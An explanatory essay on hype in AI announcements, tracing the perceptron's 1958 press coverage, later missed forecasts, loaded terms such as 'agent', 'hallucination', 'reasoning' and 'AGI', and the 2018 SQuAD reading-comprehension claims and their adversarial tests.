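# Hype in AI announcements, and how terms such as "world model" come to mean more than their technical content

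## What hype is and how long AI has had it

Hype is communication that leads people to expect more of a technology than the evidence supports. Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, has been hyped since the field got its name in 1955. Researchers, companies, funding agencies and journalists have all produced hype, usually about systems with real capabilities. Identifying it therefore requires judging how much the evidence supported at the time, and people who know the same evidence can disagree.

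### Exaggeration, fraud and forecasts

The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of benefits that hides a technology's risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not warrant. One of her examples is a trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients, which a Stanford team reported in 2016. The researchers had designed the trial to test safety alone, with no comparison group, and six of the patients suffered serious adverse effects. The Washington Post's headline described the researchers as "stunned" by an experiment that "helped stroke patient walk". The article correctly gave the number of patients and the purpose of the trial, but a reader could still come away believing that the treatment worked, without anyone needing to lie.

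Hype is different from lying. Theranos, the company that promised to run many diagnostic tests on one drop of blood, made up its claims about what its technology could do. Intemann classes that as fraud, which existing rules already cover. False statements by businesses about their use of AI, or "AI washing", can also be fraud. Hype doesn't have to include any false statements. For example, newspapers ran many stories about athletes who swore by injections of platelet-rich plasma. Most of the stories never claimed scientific support for the treatment, but they left out that several trials had found little benefit.

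Forecasts are harder to classify as hype, because every prediction goes beyond the evidence and investors and policymakers need predictions. A forecaster who explains the grounds for a prediction that later fails has only made a mistake. Intemann asks whether the evidence was good enough given the consequences of being wrong. In 2020 several heads of government promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on studies with fewer than forty patients each, and people with lupus, who depend on the drug, ran short of it. The audience also matters, because the general public mostly cannot discount promises the way experts reading a grant proposal can. On this account, enthusiasm is a legitimate aim of science communication, but it becomes hype when the speaker sacrifices accuracy that listeners need for their decisions.

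So counting how often an article mentions benefits and risks, as some studies do, is not enough to detect hype, because the risks may really be small. Intemann also uses a separate word, alarmism, for exaggerated danger. That distinction is harder to apply to AI, because a warning that overstates what a system can do exaggerates both its power and its threat. The philosopher Adriana Placani defines hype specifically for AI, as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) adopt this definition in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* and add that people who repeat an inflated claim are creating hype as well as reporting it.

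### Language models, benchmarks and human baselines

Many AI claims now concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers train on huge quantities of text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p nears 0. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities,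 adds it to the run and repeats. Calling such a system "just" a next-word predictor describes how engineers trained it but settles little about what it can do, since predicting the last line of a correct proof may take a good deal of mathematics.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In July 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, gave the press in Washington a demonstration that had these parts. He used an IBM 704 computer to simulate the perceptron, a machine he had designed that would learn to sort images. The computer received squares that lay on either the left or the right of a field, and it named the side correctly in 97 of 100 trials, when guessing would have scored about 50. But a square on the left sets off different sensors from a square on the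 right, so the program could succeed by weighing which sensors had fired, without recognising a square. Benchmark scores in general measure performance on the test items, and any broader ability claimed in an announcement is an inference from that performance.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same benchmark as an AI system, and it depends on whom the researchers tested and how. Suppose hurried volunteers average 70% on a test and specialists with more time reach 95%. A system that scores 80% is then either better than humans or much worse, depending on which baseline its makers report. Rosenblatt compared his device's learning to a child's without giving any human score. He told the New York Times that after thirty or forty squares, the device had learned to tell right from left almost the way a child does.

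### How the perceptron reached the newspapers

A result today is typically reported first in a paper, then in a company's post, a news story and a presentation for investors. LaCroix and colleagues describe AI's vocabulary spreading through the same stages, starting with conference papers. Enough documents survive from 1958 to trace the perceptron through most of them.

The narrowness of the task is usually the first detail lost between the experiment and the paper. Rosenblatt (1958) described the machine that summer in his laboratory's magazine, moving from telling left from right to the harder problem of telling squares from circles. He predicted from his theory that a perceptron with 100 "association units" (simple elements with random connections to the sensors) for each of two answers, after seeing 100 examples of each shape, would be right 92% of the time on a shape it had seen and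 85% of the time on a new one. He also acknowledged that the version he had simulated could learn only what an experimenter taught it, and that if left alone it drifted into giving the same answer to everything. He had a theorem that a modified version, whose memory traces decay, would form its own categories, but a working machine was still about a year off. The article's subtitle, however, promised a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

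The sponsor's announcement dropped qualifications that Rosenblatt had made. Rosenblatt opened his article by writing that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, used almost the same description in its *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), but said the concept had now been "successfully demonstrated and proven". It no longer distinguished the version that needed a teacher from the version that did not, and reported that the simulated system had shown in each case that it could teach itself. It did caution that the pilot machine was a year from completion, but left out Rosenblatt's statement that practical applications would not come in the immediate future.

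News stories tend to blur what a machine can do with what it is expected to do. The Times reported in July that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second story that month did give the 97 correct answers, alongside Rosenblatt's forecasts. He predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, that handling printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands was within reach, and that translating speech from one language into another was one further, difficult step away. In his own article, he had written that such prospects "cannot really be evaluated at this time". A Tulsa newspaper called the machine a Frankenstein monster, and the New Yorker said it was capable of "what amounts to original thought", while noting that nobody had built one yet.

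In 1962 Rosenblatt blamed the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", for the hype. He was only partly right. The first Times story was short and, as The Conversation's *We've been here before* notes, ran deep inside the paper. The boldest forecast came from the people who ran and funded the project, and reporters mostly repeated it. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt himself the claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduce on an assembly line and know that they exist.

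At the last stage, when a company presents to investors, the detail most likely to be left out is how long it takes to turn a result into a product. LaCroix and colleagues argue that evocative terms make a speculative future feel concrete and urgent to people who are afraid of missing out. The Navy, rather than venture capitalists, funded the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who managed that funding, later defended the publicity by saying that a government office needs press releases to keep public support. This motive is ordinary, and it is stronger for a company with a share price.

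### Promises since 1955

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a funding proposal. On 31 August 1955, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for support for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the proposal on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They thought that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the request, according to UMBC's *70 years ago today, the term Artificial Intelligence was first introduced* (2025).

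LaCroix and colleagues read the name "artificial intelligence" as a provocative label that John McCarthy picked to attract attention and funds. But in a book review reproduced in SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), McCarthy wrote that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and to avoid having to either accept its founder Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Both accounts can be true, because a new name can help a new programme with both rivals and funders. The name attached a human quality to the field's later results, years before Drew McDermott complained of researchers who name programs after the abilities they hope the programs will have.

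The proposal also contains an honest forecast that failed. It says that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle was the inability to write good enough programs. For neural networks, at least, hardware turned out to matter enormously. In the mid-1960s, researchers at Rosenblatt's laboratory were still teaching a perceptron to tell men from women, with one switch for "man / woman" and another for "wrong / right", and it mistook George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* tells that story and attributes the later success of such networks largely to graphics processors and the internet's supply of examples.

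American funding moved away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of the limits of machines like Rosenblatt's. Competition for grants contributed to this, along with the overselling that usually gets the blame. Minsky worked in the rival approach, which programmed explicit symbols and rules, and the two camps wanted the same grants. Minsky's camp had trouble with publicity too. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

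In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He judged that the field had fallen well short of its leaders' promises. His main technical complaint was combinatorial explosion. A program that weighs ten options at every step has a thousand sequences to consider after three steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that did well on toy problems stalled on real ones. Lighthill thought better of industrial automation and computer models of the brain than of the work on robots that its supporters hoped would join the two. McCarthy objected that this division of the field left out AI's actual subject, the study of problem-solving in its own right. British support still shrank sharply, and research continued at only a few universities. LaCroix and colleagues blame accumulated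 hype for this and the other "AI winters", the periods when funding dries up, though funders might make the same cuts because they had found better uses for the money.

Speech recognition has the longest string of missed dates. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that many speech researchers in the 1990s, himself included, believed natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so every year for decades. In 2005 the writer Matthew Paul Thomas collected Bill Gates's public predictions since 1997, in which Gates variously said speech recognition would be mainstream by 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini remembers the period with some embarrassment, and there is no reason to doubt that he was sincere. The first such forecast was a reasonable guess, but by the fifth, the earlier misses were relevant evidence that the forecasters left out.

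*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises that, unlike Gates's, have no set date. Promises about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, are an example. Such promises have no deadline to miss, so investment can continue for as long as the excitement does.

Each of these episodes began with a real but narrow result, or with a reasonable research plan. The speakers needed money or attention from people who could not check the work, and they described it in words for human abilities, such as intelligence, learning, perception and conversation. The resulting accounts understated the gap between the existing system and the future one.

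Many of the promises came true anyway. In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs under Yann LeCun trained neural networks to read handwritten ZIP codes for the US Postal Service. Machines now recognise faces, take spoken commands and translate speech, much as Rosenblatt predicted. Pieraccini reckons that meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Science Media Centre Spain's *How to spot hype in a scientific field* advises journalists that hyped fields often fade but still bring modest advances in the long run. Neural networks also faded, but later brought much larger advances. The claims of 1958 were still not well founded at the time, when the evidence was 97 squares. The doubters were no better at predicting the field's future. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the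 main early collection of AI research, because progress there was "barely discernible". They had a fair case on the evidence of the time, but today's language models are neural networks.

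## How familiar words keep their everyday meaning when they become technical terms

Computer researchers usually name a new invention with a familiar word. Someone gives the word a narrow technical definition and uses it in the title of a paper or the name of a product, but the public tends to hear the everyday meaning. When a critic objects, the person who used the word tends to fall back on the technical definition.

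"Agent" kept its everyday meaning after it became a technical term. In everyday use, an agent acts on their own judgement and may have to answer for the result. AI researchers long ago gave the word a modest technical meaning, a program that selects actions in response to inputs. Google later advertised AI agents as software that pursues goals and has "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". Journalists used the everyday sense in headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" If someone objects that a program cannot deserve blame, its maker can answer that an agent is only a loop that generates text and calls other software until it reaches a stopping point. LaCroix and colleagues, who put this example together, think that much of AI's vocabulary works the same way.

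### Wishful mnemonics, suggestive definitions and glosslighting

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) objected to programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. The computer would run the same instructions under any name. But a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding.

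He also applied the test to the networks of labelled points and links in which programs of the time stored knowledge. A programmer would record that happiness is a state of mind by joining HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the network records only that happiness is a G1073. The program can still follow the link, which is all it could do before. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Truly Part of You*, arguing that if random symbols replaced every English name, nobody could work out from the network that it was about happiness.

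Engineers don't write nodes with names like HAPPINESS into a language model, because training sets its internal values. People now give the wishful names to the whole system or to something it does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still lists the lure of such names among the fallacies in how people think about AI, according to the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023).

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt call a new technical term a "suggestive definition" when its everyday meaning implies something to readers that the paper hasn't shown. Calling a list of numbers that summarises a sentence a "thought vector" hints at something about thought without offering evidence, and a reviewer can hardly object because the technical definition is correct. One of their examples is Lipton's own use of "fear" for a penalty that steers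 a learning program away from situations that resemble past disasters. They don't want to abolish such language, since comparisons with the mind can be a source of ideas, but they point out that a bad term is hard to get rid of. Later authors must either use it and spread the confusion, or rename the concept and confuse readers who know the old name.

LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning for the public while keeping the ability to deny that meaning. It relies on polysemy, in which a word has two or more related meanings, as when people call both a person and a meal healthy. Most polysemy is innocent, but it becomes strategic when an audience hears the larger meaning and the speaker can deny having meant it. Strategic polysemy most closely resembles insinuation. When George W. Bush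 named the Dred Scott ruling on slavery as a wrong decision by the Supreme Court, he hinted to opponents of abortion that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, without committing himself to anything about *Roe*.

Glosslighting does not require intent to deceive. People can use a loaded political phrase such as "inner city" without knowing its history and still pass on the attitude that came with it. Similarly, a researcher can sincerely mean "agent" in its narrow technical sense and still mislead a newspaper's readers. LaCroix and colleagues call such usage strategic because its effect is foreseeable and because institutions reward it. They argue that whoever introduced the term could have coined a new one, so adding a footnote or scare quotes does not remove the responsibility.

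### Hallucination

In AI, a hallucination is output that reads well but is false, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. In medicine and ordinary speech, it is the experience of seeing or hearing something that is not there. Probably few people who read that a chatbot hallucinates imagine it seeing things, but the word can mislead them about the cause. A person who hallucinates usually perceives the world correctly the rest of the time, so readers may suppose that a chatbot normally consults the facts and occasionally fails to.

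A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Its initial training scores only how well it predicts the next token, not whether the text is true. Suppose a user asks for a source on a rare disease. Once the model has produced a likely surname and year, the words of a likely journal title have a high probability, because references in the training text follow that pattern. The probability can be high even if the article doesn't exist. Companies can make such errors rarer through further training or by connecting the model to a search engine, but the errors don't come from a separate malfunction that could be switched off.

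The people who introduced "hallucination" as a technical term do not seem to have meant it as praise for machines. LaCroix and colleagues trace it to 1982 in text processing, where it meant a complete misreading that the program produced without any sign that something was wrong. The researcher who used it thought that giving no analysis would probably be better. In image processing, from 1985, a hallucination was detail that a program invented, which was literally false but sometimes useful. The popular story credits the term to a 2015 blog post by a founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

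The word "hallucinate" causes more trouble in comparisons. LaCroix and colleagues cite the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". The claim only makes sense if "hallucinate" means "state something false", and then it needs a human baseline. The word makes that baseline easier to leave out because it seems to describe a general condition that a mind can have more or less of.

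Critics of the word "hallucination" cannot easily avoid it, because saying that language models do not hallucinate sounds like denying that they make things up. The replacements also have problems. "Confabulation", a clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented details, is closer to the mechanism but still comes from psychology, and "fabrication" suggests intent.

### Reasoning

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models do better on problems with several steps if the examples in the prompt include worked solutions. They called the method chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose a train ticket costs £14, children pay half, and a model is asked what two adults and three children pay in total. A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to 49 in one step. A model that first writes that the adults pay 28 and the children 21 then only has to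 add the two numbers, which are now part of its input.

Wei and colleagues defined a chain of thought narrowly, as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. They left open "whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'". But their paper's title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, uses the word without scare quotes, as LaCroix and colleagues note, and many more people see the title than read the caveat. OpenAI used the same vocabulary in its technical report on GPT-4, as did DeepSeek in its report on the R1 model. Some newer models have a setting called "enable_thinking", which makes their answers longer and more elaborate.

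Someone who hears that a model reasons may conclude that it can solve problems that take many connected steps. In 2022 that conclusion went beyond the evidence, which was mostly better scores on fairly short problems. The evidence is now much stronger, partly because developers no longer rely on prompts alone. In a typical method, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

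LaCroix and colleagues describe the "reasoning capabilities" in company reports as alleged improvements on standard benchmarks. This description is no longer adequate. A benchmark score might partly reflect questions from the model's training text, but the solution to an open problem cannot have been in that text. "Reasoning" is a fair word for what a system does when it solves such a problem.

The word now describes the results accurately, but a listener may also conclude from it that the written steps are the model's actual grounds for its answer, as a colleague's explanation is supposed to be. The 2022 experiments and the later scores show that writing the steps improves the answers, but they don't establish this, because a step can help without being a full record of the computation. A doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis by reading the steps could find nothing wrong with them and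 still miss what determined the diagnosis.

### Artificial general intelligence

Most people would take "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine about as capable as a person at almost everything. OpenAI has defined the term several times, and for years a contract with Microsoft depended on it.

In its charter, first published in 2018, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because the systems have to beat people rather than match them, and the wording doesn't exempt physical work. By 2024 the company was using a looser definition on its website, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where AGI meant systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically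 valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better, which leaves out physical work and makes matching humans enough. A model could be AGI under one of these definitions and not under another.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI needed a more precise definition of AGI. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) followed the clause through its published versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition was confidential, but in December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that a 2023 agreement would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about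 $100 billion.

People often shorten OpenAI's definition of AGI to "$100 billion in profit". The threshold was the ability to generate those profits, whether or not the money had arrived. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this was an extra condition, on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. But it did make a sum of money part of the definition of a kind of intelligence. A narrow program that made a fortune trading bonds would come closer to meeting the profit condition than a versatile one whose owners gave it away.

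Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the companies' agreement that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not give the definition of AGI that the panel would use.

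On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership again. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause. The day before the change, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in *Our principles*, but did not define AGI.

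On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He also suggested that the era might begin with models that operate a computer as a person does, according to Fortune (2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the press report excerpted in AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence'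 with Astra model release*.

A reader who saw only a headline, such as that of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, could reasonably suppose that Astra had passed some test for AGI, but nobody had given it one. Its scores are extraordinary, but the three that OpenAI put first are for mathematics, puzzles and cybersecurity, and a claim about most economically valuable work needs evidence from many more occupations. Brockman acknowledged part of this when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The timing fits that view, because a declaration that might once have ended Microsoft's rights had no contractual effect by September. But Brockman may also have sincerely believed that AGI had arrived and become free to say so.

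### Fair borrowing and misleading neutrality

Every science borrows everyday words, usually without harm. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance an object moves in the direction of the force, W = F × d, so a traveller who holds a suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. Travellers may find this absurd, but the difference between the two meanings doesn't affect what they buy.

Some borrowed words also lead to useful research. Behaviourist psychology, the study of learning through reward and punishment, influenced an AI method called temporal-difference learning, in which a reward is a number r. After each step the program computes an error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V(s) is the program's estimate of all future reward from the state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When δ is positive, things have gone better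 than estimated, and the program raises V(s). Neuroscientists later used the same quantity to explain what dopamine neurons signal.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a technical version of an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and simple. "Reward" meets these standards well. "AGI" is still so inexact that two people at OpenAI disagree about whether it matters. But an exact definition does not stop a word's everyday meaning from misleading the public. Biologists had a technical meaning for "fitness", and LaCroix and colleagues point out that its everyday sense still helped to spread social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to justify social inequality.

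McDermott did not think AI was unusually guilty, and expected that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults". He also condemned a name like UNDERSTAND only "until proven innocent", which allows for a program that does what its name implies. The idea of glosslighting is weak on this point, because the accusation assumes that the everyday meaning is false of the system. LaCroix and colleagues mostly take this for granted when they describe AI as "probabilistic, brittle, and tool-like". If a system can do what the everyday word implies, people who hear the word that way have understood correctly. Finding out requires testing the system, and the answer can change within a few years, as it did for much of what people mean by "reasoning".

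Neutral names can mislead too. LaCroix and colleagues say that an "agentic" system is simply a loop that generates text, interprets it, calls tools, stores the results and repeats. This is true of Astra when it works as an agent, yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which Fortune calls a tough cybersecurity challenge. A hospital network manager who heard that someone had connected a loop to the network would learn almost nothing about the danger. A meaningless label such as G0034 is good for testing whether a programmer has fooled himself, but a plain description of what the system has been shown to do is more useful to everyone else.

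LaCroix and colleagues use foreseeability to assign responsibility, but it does not separate strategic from innocent use very well. Anyone can now foresee that the public will hear nearly all of AI's vocabulary in its everyday sense, so almost every term fails the test, and even "language model" is among their examples. "Glosslighting" arguably fails too, because most readers will hear an accusation of deliberate manipulation in a word built from "gaslight", although the definition does not require intent.

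How speakers handle the definition is better evidence. Innocent users tend to keep to one meaning whoever is listening, put the definition where the people likely to misunderstand will see it, and make claims that could turn out to be false. A company that sells a "world model", for instance, can say beside the name what the model predicts and from what information. By these standards "hallucination" is mostly innocent, since its users nearly always mean false output and the word describes a fault. Wei and colleagues kept to one meaning and admitted what they did not know, but put the caveat where few people would see it. "AGI" meets these standards least well, since it has meant better performance than humans in a charter, potential profit in a contract and something spiritual in a press briefing. In September OpenAI could have said which definition it was using and what evidence showed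 that Astra met it.

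## How test scores came to be announced as "understanding"

In January 2018 Microsoft and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba announced that their software had matched people at reading comprehension. The scores were genuine and researchers respected the test, but it measured something much narrower than what schools call reading comprehension. Newspapers nevertheless reported that computers could now read better than people.

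### What a right answer required

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. They paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions. Every answer is a run of words copied from the paragraph, so a system never has to compose an answer or detect that the paragraph doesn't contain one.

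One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensation "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the accepted answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, ignoring punctuation and articles in both. Exact match requires the same words as an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the system's answer. A system that answers "under gravity" scores 0 on exact match and 2/3 on F1, because its P is 1/2 and its R is 1.

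A person answers a reading-test question by understanding the passage, but a program can also answer it by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a likely noun from it. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a fairly simple statistical model that used such clues. It found the right sentence 79% of the time but often chose the wrong words within it. Percy Liang, one of the test's creators, told The Verge in 2018 that a program asked when somebody was born will just look for dates in the passage.

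The human baseline came from online workers too. At least two more workers answered each test question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues counted the second answer to each question as the human attempt and the others as the accepted answers. They paid $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per answer. On the version of the test that the companies used, people scored 82.304% on exact match and 91.221% on F1, according to Stanford's public leaderboard.

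The difference between those two numbers suggests that people usually found the right place and disagreed about how many words to highlight. One worker chose "monsoon trough", another chose "movement of the monsoon trough", and exact match counted that as a human error. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, which one worker answered with "Edinburgh" and two with "Scottish Parliament building". The systems could learn the usual length of an accepted answer from tens of thousands of examples, while the workers got no feedback. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, told The Verge that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure people's abilities.

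### The announcements of January 2018

Alibaba's system scored 82.440 on exact match and Microsoft's scored 82.650. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of the test set as 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system beat the workers by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. The workers still led on F1, with 91.2 to Alibaba's 88.6 and Microsoft's 88.5. Researchers who followed the test knew this. A tweet that GeekWire (2018) reproduced welcomed the first model to beat people on exact match and named F1 as the next challenge.

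Alibaba's news site ran the story as *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. The story said the score was for exact match but left out F1, and it quoted Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft's headline was more careful, describing an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". Near the end of Microsoft's post, a research manager, Ming Zhou, added that people were still much better at the complexity and nuance of language. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote on LinkedIn that computers were "still a long way" from reading general text as humans do, according to the Associated Press story *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018).

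The press mostly repeated the larger claim. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, said Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is roughly the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions that make up most of it. CNN's story, published by WTKR as *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), reported that jobs would probably be lost. Newsweek's headline, listed in Georgia Tech's record of press coverage, announced that robots could now read better than humans, "putting millions of jobs at risk".

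Luo Si had encouraged this. He told reporters that machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy, and that the technology would reduce the need for human input "in an unprecedented way". His example looks like a loose version of the precipitation question. The test gives the system the paragraph that contains the answer, which is "gravity". That is probably not what someone asking about rain wants to know.

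Corrections began quickly, with the psychologist Gary Marcus warning on Twitter on 15 January that the test showed machines highlighting relevant passages, not understanding anything. The Next Web (2018) reported his warning but wrongly said that the systems could search all of Wikipedia. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has kept McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonic" in use, later put part of the blame on the test's makers. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* she applies the phrase to naming a benchmark after a general ability such as reading comprehension.

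The result was still an achievement. Pranav Rajpurkar pointed out to The Verge that before the test existed, nobody could be sure computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia.

### What happened when researchers changed the text

Six months before the announcements, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether the systems relied on shallow clues by adding to each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer but wasn't one. In the paragraph for the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", Nikola Tesla leaves for Prague. Their method changes the names and numbers in the question, picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combines them into a statement, such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Online workers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that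 contradicted the real answer.

The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage. This widely quoted figure is a worst case, because they tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. When they added just one sentence at random, the average was about 47, still a loss of more than a third. People given the same random sentences dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely gave wrong answers, they had nearly always taken them from the added sentence.

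These systems could find text that resembled an answer, but they often did not check that it was about the right person or the right year. The ordinary test rarely exposed this, since few Wikipedia paragraphs contain a near-copy of the answer about somebody else. Training one system on such sentences raised its score from 34.8 to 70.4 on the same kind of distraction, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. Jia and Liang's tests came before the systems of January 2018, but one of those systems, Microsoft's, made a similar mistake. According to the Associated Press, when asked which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in the 2015 season, it chose a player with four over one with seven.

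Miller and colleagues changed the source of the text without trying to trick the systems. They had online workers write new questions, in the same way as the original test's, about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and ran more than a hundred systems on them. Average F1 dropped by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Scores barely changed on new questions about Wikipedia, which is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition on one test had merely fitted the systems to its particular questions.

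Miller and colleagues set a human baseline by taking the test themselves, after practising on 500 examples. They scored 95.1 on the original questions and at most three points lower on the new sources. Other human scores for the original test are lower. Stanford's is 91.2, and *NewsQA* (2016), a paper that introduced a rival test, gives 80.7, using a different method. Machines overtook people in early 2017 by the *NewsQA* figure, in September 2018 by Stanford's, and not until 2020 by Miller and colleagues'.

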